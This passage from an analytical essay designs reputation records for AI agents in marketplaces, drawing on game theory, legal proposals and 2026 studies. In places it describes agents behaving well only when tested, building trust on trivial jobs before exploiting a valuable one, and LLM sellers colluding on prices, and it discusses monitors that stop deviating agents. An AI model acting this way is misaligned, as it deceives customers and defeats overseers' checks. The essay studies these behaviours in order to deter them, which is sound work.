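They compare an agent with a person who has dissociative identity disorder, whose distinct personalities share a body. A credit score would attach to that person's name, although the personality that borrowed might not be the one now asking for a loan. Courts have long disagreed about who is responsible in such cases, and agents don't even have a shared body.

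One could reply that an operator can bear the loss, as a firm's owners do. The last column of the table applies this reply to each condition.

| Condition | Why an agent fails it, according to Hu and colleagues | Can an accountable operator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The name stays while the parts behind it change | Yes, if the record names the operator |
| Past conduct predicts future conduct | Prompts, updates and long conversations change behaviour | Partly, by testing each change before release |
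| Repeated dealings | Another agent may have replaced the one that customers rated | Yes |
| Memory | Operators can wipe it and attackers can plant false memories | Yes |
| Observable conduct | An agent may behave well only when tested | No, this depends on customers and monitoring |
| Sensitivity to penalties | A penalty leaves no lasting trace in fixed weights | Yes, through lost income |
| Costly identity | A copy or a new name costs almost nothing | Only if the operator cannot restart |
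| Learning from others' penalties | Each agent works alone and does not see what happened to others | Yes |

The weakest step is the claim that the rated party must feel the penalty itself. In the seller example, the loss of 9 only has to reach somebody who can change what the agent does. Hu and colleagues answer that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who face prosecution. But an operator has the same relation to its agent as those people have to the firm, and Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators accountable works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable.

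They expect it to fail later for two reasons. When agents hire agents that hire others, the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct he neither understood nor controlled. Some agents may also have no owner, because another agent launched them, their owner abandoned them, or they earn enough to pay for their own computing. Records would work badly in both cases. However, a marketplace can refuse to list an agent unless somebody answers for it, just as a bank can refuse to open an anonymous account.

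Fixed weights also don't prevent an agent from responding to a future loss. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' game responded to a future loss described in the prompt. Hu and colleagues themselves warn of agents that cooperate until they have won enough trust and then exploit it. An agent that can plan such a betrayal can also consider what it would lose.

Two of their objections still hold after the reply. An operator can change an agent's behaviour while its ratings stay the same, and it can drop a bad name and return under another. Their proposed constraints help with the unannounced changes. They would tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They would also continuously compare the agent's actions with a declared specification and stop it automatically if it deviates. Tying identity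 to configuration is more a repair to a reputation record than a replacement for it. A monitor can stop an agent from overspending, but it is unlikely to detect whether the research the agent has just sold is worthless, which is the kind of cheating in the seller example.

A better design is to attach the record to the operator and include in each entry the configuration that did the job. A customer can then see, for example, that all of an operator's 500 good ratings date from before it changed the model. The operator keeps its reputation through every update but cannot present the old ratings as evidence about the new agent. This design does not solve the problem of restarts.

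### What restarts cost honest newcomers

If customers trust new identities at once, the seller can cheat, return under a new name and cheat again. It earns 5 in every round, worth 50 in total, compared with 10 for honest work. Customers can prevent this by treating newcomers badly, for example by paying a new identity nothing for its first few rounds. A five-round wait costs a returning cheat 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or 3.69, which is less than the 4 it gains by cheating. A six-round wait costs it 4.22, which is more. A seller that cheats whenever it can would earn a total of 10.67 with a five-round wait and 9.58 with a six-round wait, so six rounds is the shortest wait that makes honest work more profitable.

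Honest newcomers have to wait as well, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. An honest new seller would be worth 10 if customers hired it immediately. Waiting six rounds without income reduces that to 5.31, a loss of nearly half.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a loss of this kind is unavoidable when players can change names freely. In their game, strangers meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest players earn 1 each, a player who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can read the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by cheating only those who misbehaved in the last round. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a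 cheat can return as a newcomer and be treated honestly.

Players can sustain cooperation by all agreeing to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake or malicious player ruins the market. Friedman and Resnick's sturdier solution is to impose dues on newcomers. Newcomers play honestly, but established players cheat them just often enough that nobody wants to become a newcomer again. In a large market with few mistakes, where a tenth of the players leave each round, established players cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time, and the dues use up about 5 per cent of the value that full cooperation would have created. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes.

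Their 5 per cent is much less than the seller's 47 for two reasons. First, cheating gains only 1 in their game, so smaller dues are enough. Second, half of what a cheated newcomer loses goes to the established player. When customers refuse to hire newcomers, nobody receives the income the newcomers would have earned. Letting newcomers work for little or no pay, with the customer paying only after checking the result, is therefore less wasteful. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and newcomers trading cards for the game Magic had to send theirs first.

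Software can avoid some dues that people cannot. If the only dues are a waiting period, an operator can register a dozen identities in advance and let them age while its current agent is still earning. After cheating, the operator can switch to an identity that has already waited long enough. Dues deter such an operator only if every identity requires something from it, such as unpaid work or a fee.

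An entry fee is the simplest cost to impose, but it affects people unequally. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee must exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 that a rich player gains by cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in the whole game. A fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating would therefore exclude poor players. Among AI operators, a fee that a large company would notice could exclude a student with one good agent.

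They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given market and that need not reveal who the person is. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She then has a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption does the same electronically. Anyone may still use an unsigned pseudonym, but others have no reason to trust it. Newcomers with signed pseudonyms no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because a cheat cannot return as a newcomer.

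An AI agent's identifier would have to belong to its operator, since the agent can copy itself or be copied. The scheme also assumes that each applicant already has a verified identity and that the intermediary can count applicants. Those conditions are harder to meet with companies, because one person can found several.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

The seller example assumes that every job is the same size. In practice, an agent with better ratings usually attracts more and larger jobs, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out which effect is stronger.

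In their model, a reputation has a level, which is how good the ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. A perfect score from three jobs attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. Level and maturity determine v, the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. In each round, an honest agent earns a fee f on every unit of v and decides how much to spend on quality. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of v, pays a fixed reset cost, and continues from a worse position, either under a new name or under the old one with a lower score.

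The comparison is simplest when ratings change very slowly. Honest work is then worth f × v in every round, or f × v/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating brings in θ × v once. A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

θ > f/(1 − δ).

In the seller example, the agent takes 5 by cheating for every 1 it earns honestly, and 1/(1 − δ) is 10, so growth makes it more reliable. Growth can easily have the opposite effect. In one case computed by Gatta and colleagues, an agent can steal 70 per cent of the volume it handles and earns a fee of 6 per cent, with δ at 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.6, less than 0.7. With their reset cost of 0.05, the formula implies that the agent stays honest while it handles less than about 45 per cent of the largest possible volume, and steals above that. Customers who trust it more as its history grows therefore put themselves at greater risk. If δ rises to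 0.95, the right-hand side becomes 1.2 and a good reputation again encourages honesty.

Hu and colleagues describe how an agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in hours and then use the resulting score to win one valuable job. Limiting the size of an agent's next job based on the value of its past jobs, rather than their number, would make this slower and less profitable.

The model also shows that blocking restarts is not enough to deter cheating. Gatta and colleagues compared agents that had to start over after cheating with agents that kept their names but received a lower score. Cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations for agents that kept their names, because they also kept part of their long history. An operator with a thousand good ratings has no need to abandon its name if one fraud barely moves the average.

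These results come from equations rather than observed markets. The model assumes that cheating always incurs the penalty, and it leaves out operators who run several identities at once. When ratings change quickly, the simple rule above no longer holds, and a better reputation can make cheating more or less tempting, depending on the reputation level.

### What a stake adds and what it costs

A stake is a deposit that an agent or operator forfeits if somebody shows that it misbehaved. It can deter cheating even if the record has no effect. If restarting is free and immediate, a seller loses no future income by cheating, so the stake must be at least 4 to cancel the gain. If whoever judges these cases confirms only half of all cheating, the stake must be 8. A stake can also make up for a weak record. A cheat that must wait three rounds to return loses 2.44, so a stake of 1.56 covers the rest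 of the gain. For the job that pays 12 for cheating and 1 for honest work, a seller that cannot restart already has 9 at risk and needs a stake of only 2.

Stakes cost honest sellers money too, because they cannot invest it elsewhere. If a seller could have earned 3 per cent a round on its stake of 4, it loses 0.12 a round, or 1.2 in total, much less than the 4.69 that an honest newcomer loses during a six-round wait. Stakes are therefore the better protection for newcomers who can afford them, but like entry fees they exclude those who cannot. A marketplace can reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits.

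Gatta and colleagues found a point at which this cost starts to undermine the deterrent. For each unit of stake, an honest agent pays *a* per round, or *a*/(1 − δ) over its lifetime, while a cheat loses the unit once. If *a* is greater than 1 − δ (0.1 in the seller example), a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Within the limits they set, and with slowly changing ratings, this never made an honest agent dishonest. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the fee it protects.

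A larger stake also lowered quality. Gatta and colleagues proved that agents that are always honest put in less effort as the required stake rises, because each extra customer then brings them less profit. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

Somebody must decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Friedman and Resnick considered such bonds but preferred entry fees on this point, because a fee requires no authority to judge misconduct. ERC-8004 provides no such authority. As Gatta and colleagues point out, it gives an agent a lasting identity on the blockchain but does not establish who backs the agent financially.

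### Who answers for the agent

The law could provide both a judge and someone to pay damages, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to do this. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation that would be legally accountable for everything the agent does. The other is to make the agent a legal person, as the law did with corporations, so that others can sue it in its own name. The agent would then need to control assets that a court could seize.

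Registration puts more wealth behind each promise, but courts may hesitate to take that wealth. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable events. A principal is normally liable only for what its agent had real or apparent authority to do. That limit is hard to apply when the instruction is as general as "go make $1 million". Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents will probably need new rules on liability and authority, and that these rules will affect how developers build the agents.

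Legal personhood avoids the question of what the owner could have foreseen, but it limits the loss to the agent's own assets. If the agent in the seller example owns assets worth 2 and restarting is free, a court can take only 2 from it after it has gained 4. The owner also has a strong incentive to withdraw profits as they arrive, let the agent go bankrupt and create another. Seizable assets are in effect a stake that a court controls, so they need the same minimum size as a stake. Without that minimum, legal personhood would give operators a lawful way to restart.

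Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an intermediate option, the "algorithmic corporation", which Hu and colleagues discuss with some sympathy. People would own it and AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI systems controlling their own resources will organise themselves into lasting entities with coherent aims, which the law could then hold responsible.

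Registration needs an identifier that links an agent to whoever answers for it. Chan and co-authors have proposed IDs for AI agents that would carry safety certificates, the deployer's name and a history of incidents. Hu and colleagues argue that these IDs would be less reliable than aircraft tail numbers, because an airframe is physically stable and needs a new certificate when modified, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model overnight and keep the same ID. This is a fair objection to using the incident history to predict an agent's behaviour, but a weaker one to using the ID as a deterrent, because the deployer's name stays the same when the model changes. For most markets, registration to an accountable operator is the better of the two legal routes, with a stake required where the operator is too poor or too far away to sue.

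### Identity rules in 2026

Governments have begun to plan such registers. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, which covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that provide these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use the platforms' special interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking its duties, which include keeping auditable records. The national standards institute, NIST, would choose or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions.

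The bill would thus attach a bad record to the provider, which would lose access for all its agents at once. That is a heavy penalty for a company with many customers, but it does not fall on a user who gives a well-behaved agent dishonest instructions. The bill also does not specify who pays when a registered agent exceeds its authority. It was before the Senate commerce committee in July and will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

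Three Chinese government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, published guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, but these do not give agents a compulsory identity either. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), they call for officials to "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers, deployment and certificates. A separate item calls for industry bodies to set up voluntary credit evaluations of developers, platforms and service providers, with penalties for false advertising and for hiding defects. A bad entry would therefore follow the company rather than the agent it had sold.

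## Choosing what each entry must say

In the seller example, an entry that reads "this agent cheated" is enough, because only the seller can cheat and a customer who distrusts it can hire another. But when agents swap data or each do half of a joint job, both sides can cheat. An agent's only way to punish a partner with a bad record may then be to hold back its own half. If entries record only that an agent cheated, this punishment looks like another offence.

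### A chain of three agents

Suppose agents meet in pairs to swap data sets, and each has to send its own before it sees the other's. Agent A's record shows that it sent junk to earlier partners. On Tuesday it meets agent B, which expects junk and so sends junk as well. On Wednesday B meets agent C, which has a clean record. C looks B up and finds only the entry "sent junk on Tuesday". C cannot tell whether B cheated an honest partner or protected itself from a known cheat, so it sends junk too. Now C also has a bad entry, and its next partner will have the same reason to distrust it.

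B could have kept its record clean by sending A real data, but then A would have profited from cheating again. If the entry had read "B sent junk, and so did A", C could have seen that B hadn't exploited anyone.

The bare entry belongs to a first-order record. A second-order record depends on what both sides did in the same dealing.

### From standing to labels

Biologists ran into B's problem with Nowak and Sigmund's image score. The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids it, called standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing, so refusing to help a known defector doesn't affect one's own standing. Later work identified eight rules, the "leading eight", that all treat such a refusal as justified. In simulations for *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that began by always defecting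 could learn the cooperative strategy that goes with each of the eight.

People seem to judge a refusal to help without considering whether it was justified. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment with 23 groups of six people, each with a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told never to help. Participants who refused to help this player then received less help themselves, almost as if the others were using image scores. Milinski thinks this happens because judging by standing requires too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, you need to know whether the other person's own last refusal was justified, and so on back through earlier refusals. A registry for AI agents can avoid this problem by storing each partner's standing at the time of the dealing.

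Economists had worked on similar rules. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change systematically. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proved a related result in 1995, but their punishments last forever and their proof doesn't allow for errors. In both cases, an agent's new label can depend on its partner's label and on what both of them did, so these labels can contain more information than a second-order record.

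Takahashi (2010) asked whether players could cooperate with much less information, seeing only their current partner's past actions. He found that they can, but the equilibrium that works for all payoffs is delicate because it requires every player to be always exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result does not survive even a tiny cost of reading the record. An agent that earns the same whatever it does has no reason to pay for information about its partner. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, report experimental evidence that showing paid participants their partners' past play may not raise cooperation by itself.

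### The model of Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, asked which records can keep nearly everybody honest when players have a definite reason for what they do and the record contains mistakes. Their model works like this:

1. The population is so large that nobody meets the same partner twice. In each round, every player meets another at random.
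2. After each round a player stays in the market with probability γ, and newcomers with empty records replace those who leave. At γ = 0.9 an average career lasts ten rounds. Players do not otherwise discount the future, so γ plays the part that δ plays in the seller example.
3. Each player sees its partner's record and nothing else about the partner.
4. After the dealing, an update rule produces each player's new record. In the most general case the rule uses the player's old record *r*, the partner's record *r′*, the player's action *a* and the partner's action *a′*. A second-order record uses *r*, *a* and *a′*. A first-order record uses only *r* and *a*.
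5. With a small probability, ε, the new entry is wrong.

Clark and colleagues then looked for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which no player can do better by changing only its own conduct. They considered only strict equilibria, in which any other choice would leave the player worse off, which rules out Takahashi's indifferent players. For most results they also required that no two partners could both do better by switching to another equilibrium in their dealings with each other. They define a record as supporting honesty if the share of honest choices approaches 100 per cent as careers become long and errors rare.

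Second-order records pass this test in every prisoner's dilemma. More generally, they can support any action that, if everybody takes it, leaves players better off than the worst their partners could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are in good standing if, in every dealing on their record, either both sides were honest or both cheated. Two players in good standing are honest with each other, and in any other pairing both cheat. B therefore keeps its good standing after Tuesday. Its entry doesn't need to mention A's history, because A's cheating that day shows that A was in bad standing.

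Taken literally, the rule also demotes an honest agent that was cheated, because only one side of the deal was honest. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this, and a designer should demote only an agent that cheated an honest partner.

More seriously, the rule works only if both sides commit before seeing what the other has done. Suppose A, the known cheat, sends real data first. If B then sends junk, its entry will show that it cheated an honest partner, so B has to be honest. A can repeat this with every partner, so its bad record does it no harm. Clark and colleagues show that neither first-order nor second-order records can sustain honest trade in a strict equilibrium if players can move early in this way. Records that also depend on the partner's record can sustain it whatever the order of moves. Since a software agent can send a file the moment a deal opens, a registry should store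 the partner's standing as well as its conduct.

### When a first-order record is enough

eBay and Amazon show buyers only first-order information, so it matters when that is sufficient. The answer depends on two numbers. Set the profit from mutual honesty at 1 and from mutual cheating at 0, as in Milgrom and colleagues' single trade. Let *g* be the extra profit from cheating an honest partner, and *l* the loss from being honest with a cheat. In that trade, cheating brought in 5 instead of 1 and the victim lost 4, so *g* and *l* are both 4.

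In a first-order record, an entry for cheating costs an agent the same future income whoever its partner was. Call that cost *x*. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains why *x* has to lie within a band. It must be more than *g*, or agents will cheat honest partners. It must be less than *l*, or agents will let a known cheat exploit them sooner than take a bad entry for resisting. Hence

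*g* < *x* < *l*.

In Milgrom and colleagues' trade, no value of *x* works, because it would have to be both above 4 and below 4. Clark and colleagues proved that whenever *g* is at least as large as *l*, universal cheating is the only strict equilibrium under any first-order record. Nowak and Sigmund's giving game also meets this condition if both players can give, because refusing saves the same cost *c* whatever the other player does, which makes *g* equal to *l*.

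Once the record contains errors, a gap between *g* and *l* is not always enough. The full condition is

*g* < *l*, and either *g* < 1 or *l* > *g* + *g*².

Four sets of payoffs show how it works:

| Both honest | Cheating an honest partner | Honest with a cheat | Both cheat | *g* | *l* | Can a first-order record support honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | No, *g* is not below *l* |
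| 1 | 5 | −10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | No, *l* would have to exceed 20 |
| 1 | 5 | −25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | Yes, but only with "supercooperators" |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

In the last row, a bad entry has to cost between 0.5 and 1. If one entry ruined an agent for good, it would cost about 9 at γ = 0.9, as in the seller example, and B would give in to every cheat it met. Clark and colleagues weaken the penalty by dividing the rounds into separate series, so that an entry affects only later rounds in its own series. With eight series, an entry made today counts 8, 16 and 24 rounds from now, and so on, and costs

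0.9⁸ / (1 − 0.9⁸) = 0.76,

which falls inside the band. A designer with a bare record therefore can't simply make penalties as heavy as possible, because a heavy penalty also deters the enforcers.

The condition *g* < 1 comes from the bad entries that enforcers collect. Errors ensure that a market always contains a few cheats. Let *p* be the share of enforcers, who are honest with honest partners and cheat cheats, and suppose that everybody else always cheats. An enforcer earns *p* per round on average. With probability 1 − *p* it meets a cheat, retaliates and takes a bad entry that costs it more than *g*. Even an enforcer with the best possible record can therefore expect less than *p* − (1 − *p*)*g* per round. The average player earns *p*², because trade is honest only when two enforcers meet. The enforcer with the best record cannot be worse off than the average player, so

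*p* − (1 − *p*)*g* > *p*², which simplifies to *p* > *g*.

Since *p* is a share of the population, *g* has to be below 1.

If *g* is 1 or more, honest trade needs what Clark and colleagues call supercooperators, players who are honest even with known cheats. They would rather lose *l* than get another bad entry, because they already have so many that one more would ruin them. In Clark and colleagues' equilibrium, players start out as cheats, become enforcers after a certain number of bad entries, and become supercooperators after some more. After one further bad entry, they cheat for the rest of their careers. Supercooperators get few new bad entries, so fewer players reach that last stage and enforcers have fewer cheats to punish.

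Supercooperators also attract cheats. Somebody who cheats for life earns 1 + *g* from each supercooperator, so the supercooperators' share, *s*, must stay below 1/(1 + *g*). The earlier condition on enforcers becomes *p* + *s*(*l* − *g*) > *g*. If *g* is 4, *s* can be at most just under 0.2, which leaves about 0.8 for *p*. The left side is then about 2 when *l* is 10, which is too low, and about 5 when *l* is 25, which is enough. The two sides are equal at about *l* = 20. The result is exact, but it isn't a practical design, because no marketplace would tell newcomers to begin by cheating.

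### Recording a refusal as a refusal

It is often easier to let agents walk away. Suppose either partner can call off a deal before it starts, leaving both with less than honest trade would bring. Nobody is tempted to walk away from an honest partner, so the registry need not penalise walking away, and agents can safely use it against cheats. Clark and colleagues proved that first-order records can then support cooperation whatever *g* and *l* are. They also found that a bare record is enough when only one side can be tempted to cheat, as in the seller example.

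A simulation in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* supports the same conclusion. Standing produced cooperation in 85 per cent of cases when the program assigned partners and in 96 per cent when agents could choose their own. Image scoring did equally well when agents could choose.

For this to work, an entry needs separate values for "declined" and "failed to deliver". "Declined" should be available only until one side has paid or started work, because otherwise a cheat could take the money and then decline. After that point, the entry again needs to show what both sides did.

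### Six fields

Some of what an entry should record concerns an agent's skill more than its honesty. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a record system for agents that debug, patch and audit software. In its example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, checked by automated tests. Another has done only 50 debugging jobs, with 88 per cent success, but also 30 security audits, with 85 per cent success, checked by human experts. A customer needs an audit of a program that handles $10 million. A single overall score would favour the first agent, although finding security holes is a different skill from fixing bugs. If the first agent had also done ten audits, but only automatic scanners had checked them, they would still be weak evidence of its auditing skill.

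Chishti and colleagues would therefore keep a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each event on a card has seven fields: the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. Strength is a ranking, with automatic code analysis at the bottom, running tests above it and expert review by somebody trying to break the result at the top. The proposal is a design without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure strength. Its list also has no field for the customer's conduct or for the agent's version, so an entry needs more. B's swap with A could look like this:

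| Field | Entry for agent B | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| What each side promised | 10,000 traffic readings from B for 10,000 weather readings from A | Treating a disappointed partner as a cheated one |
| What each side did, and when | Both sent junk; neither had seen the other's file | Punishing B for punishing A |
| Partner's standing at the start | A: bad, for sending junk before | Letting A escape punishment by sending first |
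| Type of task | Data supply | Hiring B for a security audit |
| How somebody checked the result | Automatic comparison with public readings | Trusting a weak check as much as a strong one |
| Agent's version | Fingerprint of B's model, prompt and tools | Crediting a new model with an old one's work |

A written promise also makes it possible to treat an accidental breach differently from fraud, which matters for deciding when entries expire.

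Using separate cards leaves less evidence on each one. With only 30 audits, an observed success rate of 85 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68 and 94 per cent. Separate cards can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the agent in the seller example earns its income equally from three types of work. If an entry for cheating affects only one card, the agent gains 4 by cheating and risks losing 3 instead of 9, so it cheats. An entry for cheating should therefore appear on every card, while entries about skill should stay on the card for that type of work.

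The field for conduct is the hardest to fill in reliably. As Clark and colleagues note, an agent that reports only on its partner has no reason to lie, because the report does not affect its own record. A second-order entry affects both records. Wolitzky recounts that when buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. A buyer who expects retaliation may not report a bad seller. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers receive ratings, which protects buyers but loses the second-order information. A registry for agents could instead collect both accounts before publishing either.

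Airbnb comes closest to a second-order record among the platforms that Clark and colleagues compare, because users can look up what a prospective partner wrote about past partners. An ERC-8004 rating does not have to record the client's conduct, though the optional fuller account can hold all six fields.

### Who turns entries into a verdict

A registry can publish only the six fields and let readers judge them, or it can also publish each agent's standing. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, give a reason for publishing the standing. They showed 21 language models 43,200 short cases in which one person helped or refused to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models agreed about conduct towards people with a good reputation, but they disagreed about refusing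 to help someone with a bad one, as B did.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everybody shares one public opinion of each member. On an index where 1 is full cooperation, image scoring reached about 0.51 and standing 0.75. A stricter rule called stern judging, which also condemns anybody who helps someone with a bad reputation, reached 0.96. Most of the models judged by some mixture of image scoring and standing. The judgements of Llama 3.3 70B, the model closest to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when members formed their own opinions, because they disagreed about who was bad. Judgements close to image scoring were only moderately successful but held up much better.

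A rule that uses the partner's reputation is therefore useful only if everybody applies it to the same facts and reaches the same answer. Software can do this easily by using a published formula to compute standing from the entries. Better prompts may not be a substitute. When Pires and colleagues told several models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring, which does worse than standing when reputations are public. Newer models may judge differently, but *CoopEval* also found that the models it tested cooperated slightly less when they could see how a partner's own partners had behaved. That is another reason to give agents a computed standing along with the raw history.

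### Who may read the record

Agents can use a record of past conduct to punish cheats, but sellers can also use a record of past prices to punish a rival for charging less. Suppose two agents bid for each job, each facing a new rival every time, and the customer takes the lower bid or tosses a coin if the bids are equal. The work costs the agents nothing, so each earns 5 on average if both ask 10, and 3 if both ask 6. An agent that asks 6 against a rival's 10 earns 6, and the rival earns nothing.

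The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price at 10 corresponds to honesty. Each seller earns 2 more when both keep the price at 10 than in a price war, so on Clark and colleagues' scale *g* is (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 and *l* is (3 − 0)/2 = 1.5. These values meet both parts of the condition, so a bare list of past bids can sustain price-fixing in this market, although a bare list of past conduct cannot sustain honest trade at Milgrom and colleagues' payoffs.

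Pricing software can reach such an outcome without anyone planning it. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed that simple learning programs could arrive at prices above the competitive level in repeated competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports field evidence that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where both firms in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

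Language models can do the same, and they can keep prices higher when they know more about their rivals' past prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets with sellers based on the model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers instructed to maximise long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. When one of them had less access to its rival's past prices, the figure fell to 7 per cent. That fits the theory, because a seller that cannot reliably see a price cut cannot credibly threaten to punish it. The markup also depended on the number of sellers. It was 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, so open price histories are most dangerous in narrow markets with few specialists.

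The form of the history may matter too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that read a raw list of past prices, including their rival's, and set one price each round could keep prices high. Agents that read summaries of their own profits, and revised a range of possible prices only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. These set-ups differ in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the history. Hiding prices does not guarantee competitive prices either. Two copies of UCB, a standard learning program, kept prices near the ceiling although each learned only from its own profits. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memories divided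 up markets without exchanging messages.

A record system can at least avoid making collusion easier. Customers need to know whether an agent kept its promises, but they can learn its current prices by asking for a quote. The public part of an entry can therefore show whether each side delivered or paid as agreed, and give the job's value only in broad bands. Bands are enough for a marketplace that limits an agent's next job by the value of its past ones. Only the two parties and whoever settles disputes should see the exact terms and any details of how an agent cheated, since Vaid's results suggest others might copy the cheating. Showing exact prices only to customers would not help, because a seller's agent can easily pose as a customer.

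Public blockchains make this separation difficult because everybody can read them. If an ERC-8004 rating links to a public proof of payment that shows the amount, rivals can compile a price list from the ratings. A designer should also limit what counts as an offence. If sellers could enter complaints about each other, they could use the record to blacklist a seller that undercuts them. Only a party to a deal should be able to report a breach, and only of a promise the other party made.

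## Keeping agents from deleting entries

Even a complete entry deters nobody if the agent can freely delete it. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, proved that customers can produce surprisingly little honesty by ignoring the lack of complaints and rewarding agents with long lists of good jobs instead. This is true even though an agent that can delete bad entries still cannot invent good ones.

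### Eleven honest jobs

Harry Pei, an economist at Northwestern University, studied a population so large that nobody meets the same partner twice. Each dealing adds an entry to both agents' records. Before meeting the next partner, an agent may delete any of its entries. The partner sees only the remaining entries, not the agent's age or how many entries it deleted. An agent can therefore delete its bad entries and keep the good ones, which it would lose in a restart.

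In the seller example his argument has four steps, with continuation values taken at the start of a round:

1. Whatever the agent does on this job, it can delete the new entry and begin the next round with the record it has now. Its continuation value therefore never falls.
2. By working honestly the agent gives up 4 today. Income one round later is worth 0.9 as much, so an honest job has to raise the continuation value by at least 4/0.9 = 4.44.
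3. That value cannot exceed 50, which is what the agent would earn by cheating a new customer in every round for ever, and it cannot fall below 0.
4. Since 50/4.44 = 11.25, there is room for only 11 such rises.

The agent is therefore honest at most 11 times, or in about 1 per cent of its jobs if its working life averages 1,000 jobs. Pei's main theorem generalises this result. As working lives grow longer, the share of honest dealings shrinks towards zero in every equilibrium. This holds even when entries depend on what both sides did. These richer entries otherwise help agents punish cheats, but not if agents can delete them.

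Eleven is an upper limit, and the true number in the seller example is probably zero. After its last rise, the agent has no reason to be honest and cheats everybody. Customers who see that record can work this out and won't hire the agent, so the record is worth nothing. The honest job that completed the record was therefore not worth doing, and the same reasoning applies to every shorter record, down to the empty one. Pei (2023) proved in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* that a seller whose customers each buy once will always cheat if deleting an entry costs less than honest work and customers know that every seller is out for profit.

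The figure of 11 also depends on an assumption that may not suit AI agents. Pei separates two reasons for discounting later income, which are that the agent may leave the market and that its operator may be impatient. For an agent that expects 1,000 jobs, a discount factor of 0.9 means that the operator values the next job's income about 10 per cent less only because it comes later. That is implausible for software that finishes a job every minute. If the operator were not impatient, the same arithmetic would allow about 1,249 honest jobs, which is more than the agent expects to do. Pei derives a second limit that holds however patient the operator is, and with the seller's payoffs it comes to 71 per cent of rounds. The collapse from the longest record downwards does not depend on impatience either, so it is the more worrying result for fast-working agents.

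### When deletion is uncertain or expensive

Real agents won't always succeed in deleting an entry. Suppose the seller gets one attempt after each bad entry. It stays honest as long as the attempt succeeds at most five times in nine, because the expected loss is still at least 4.

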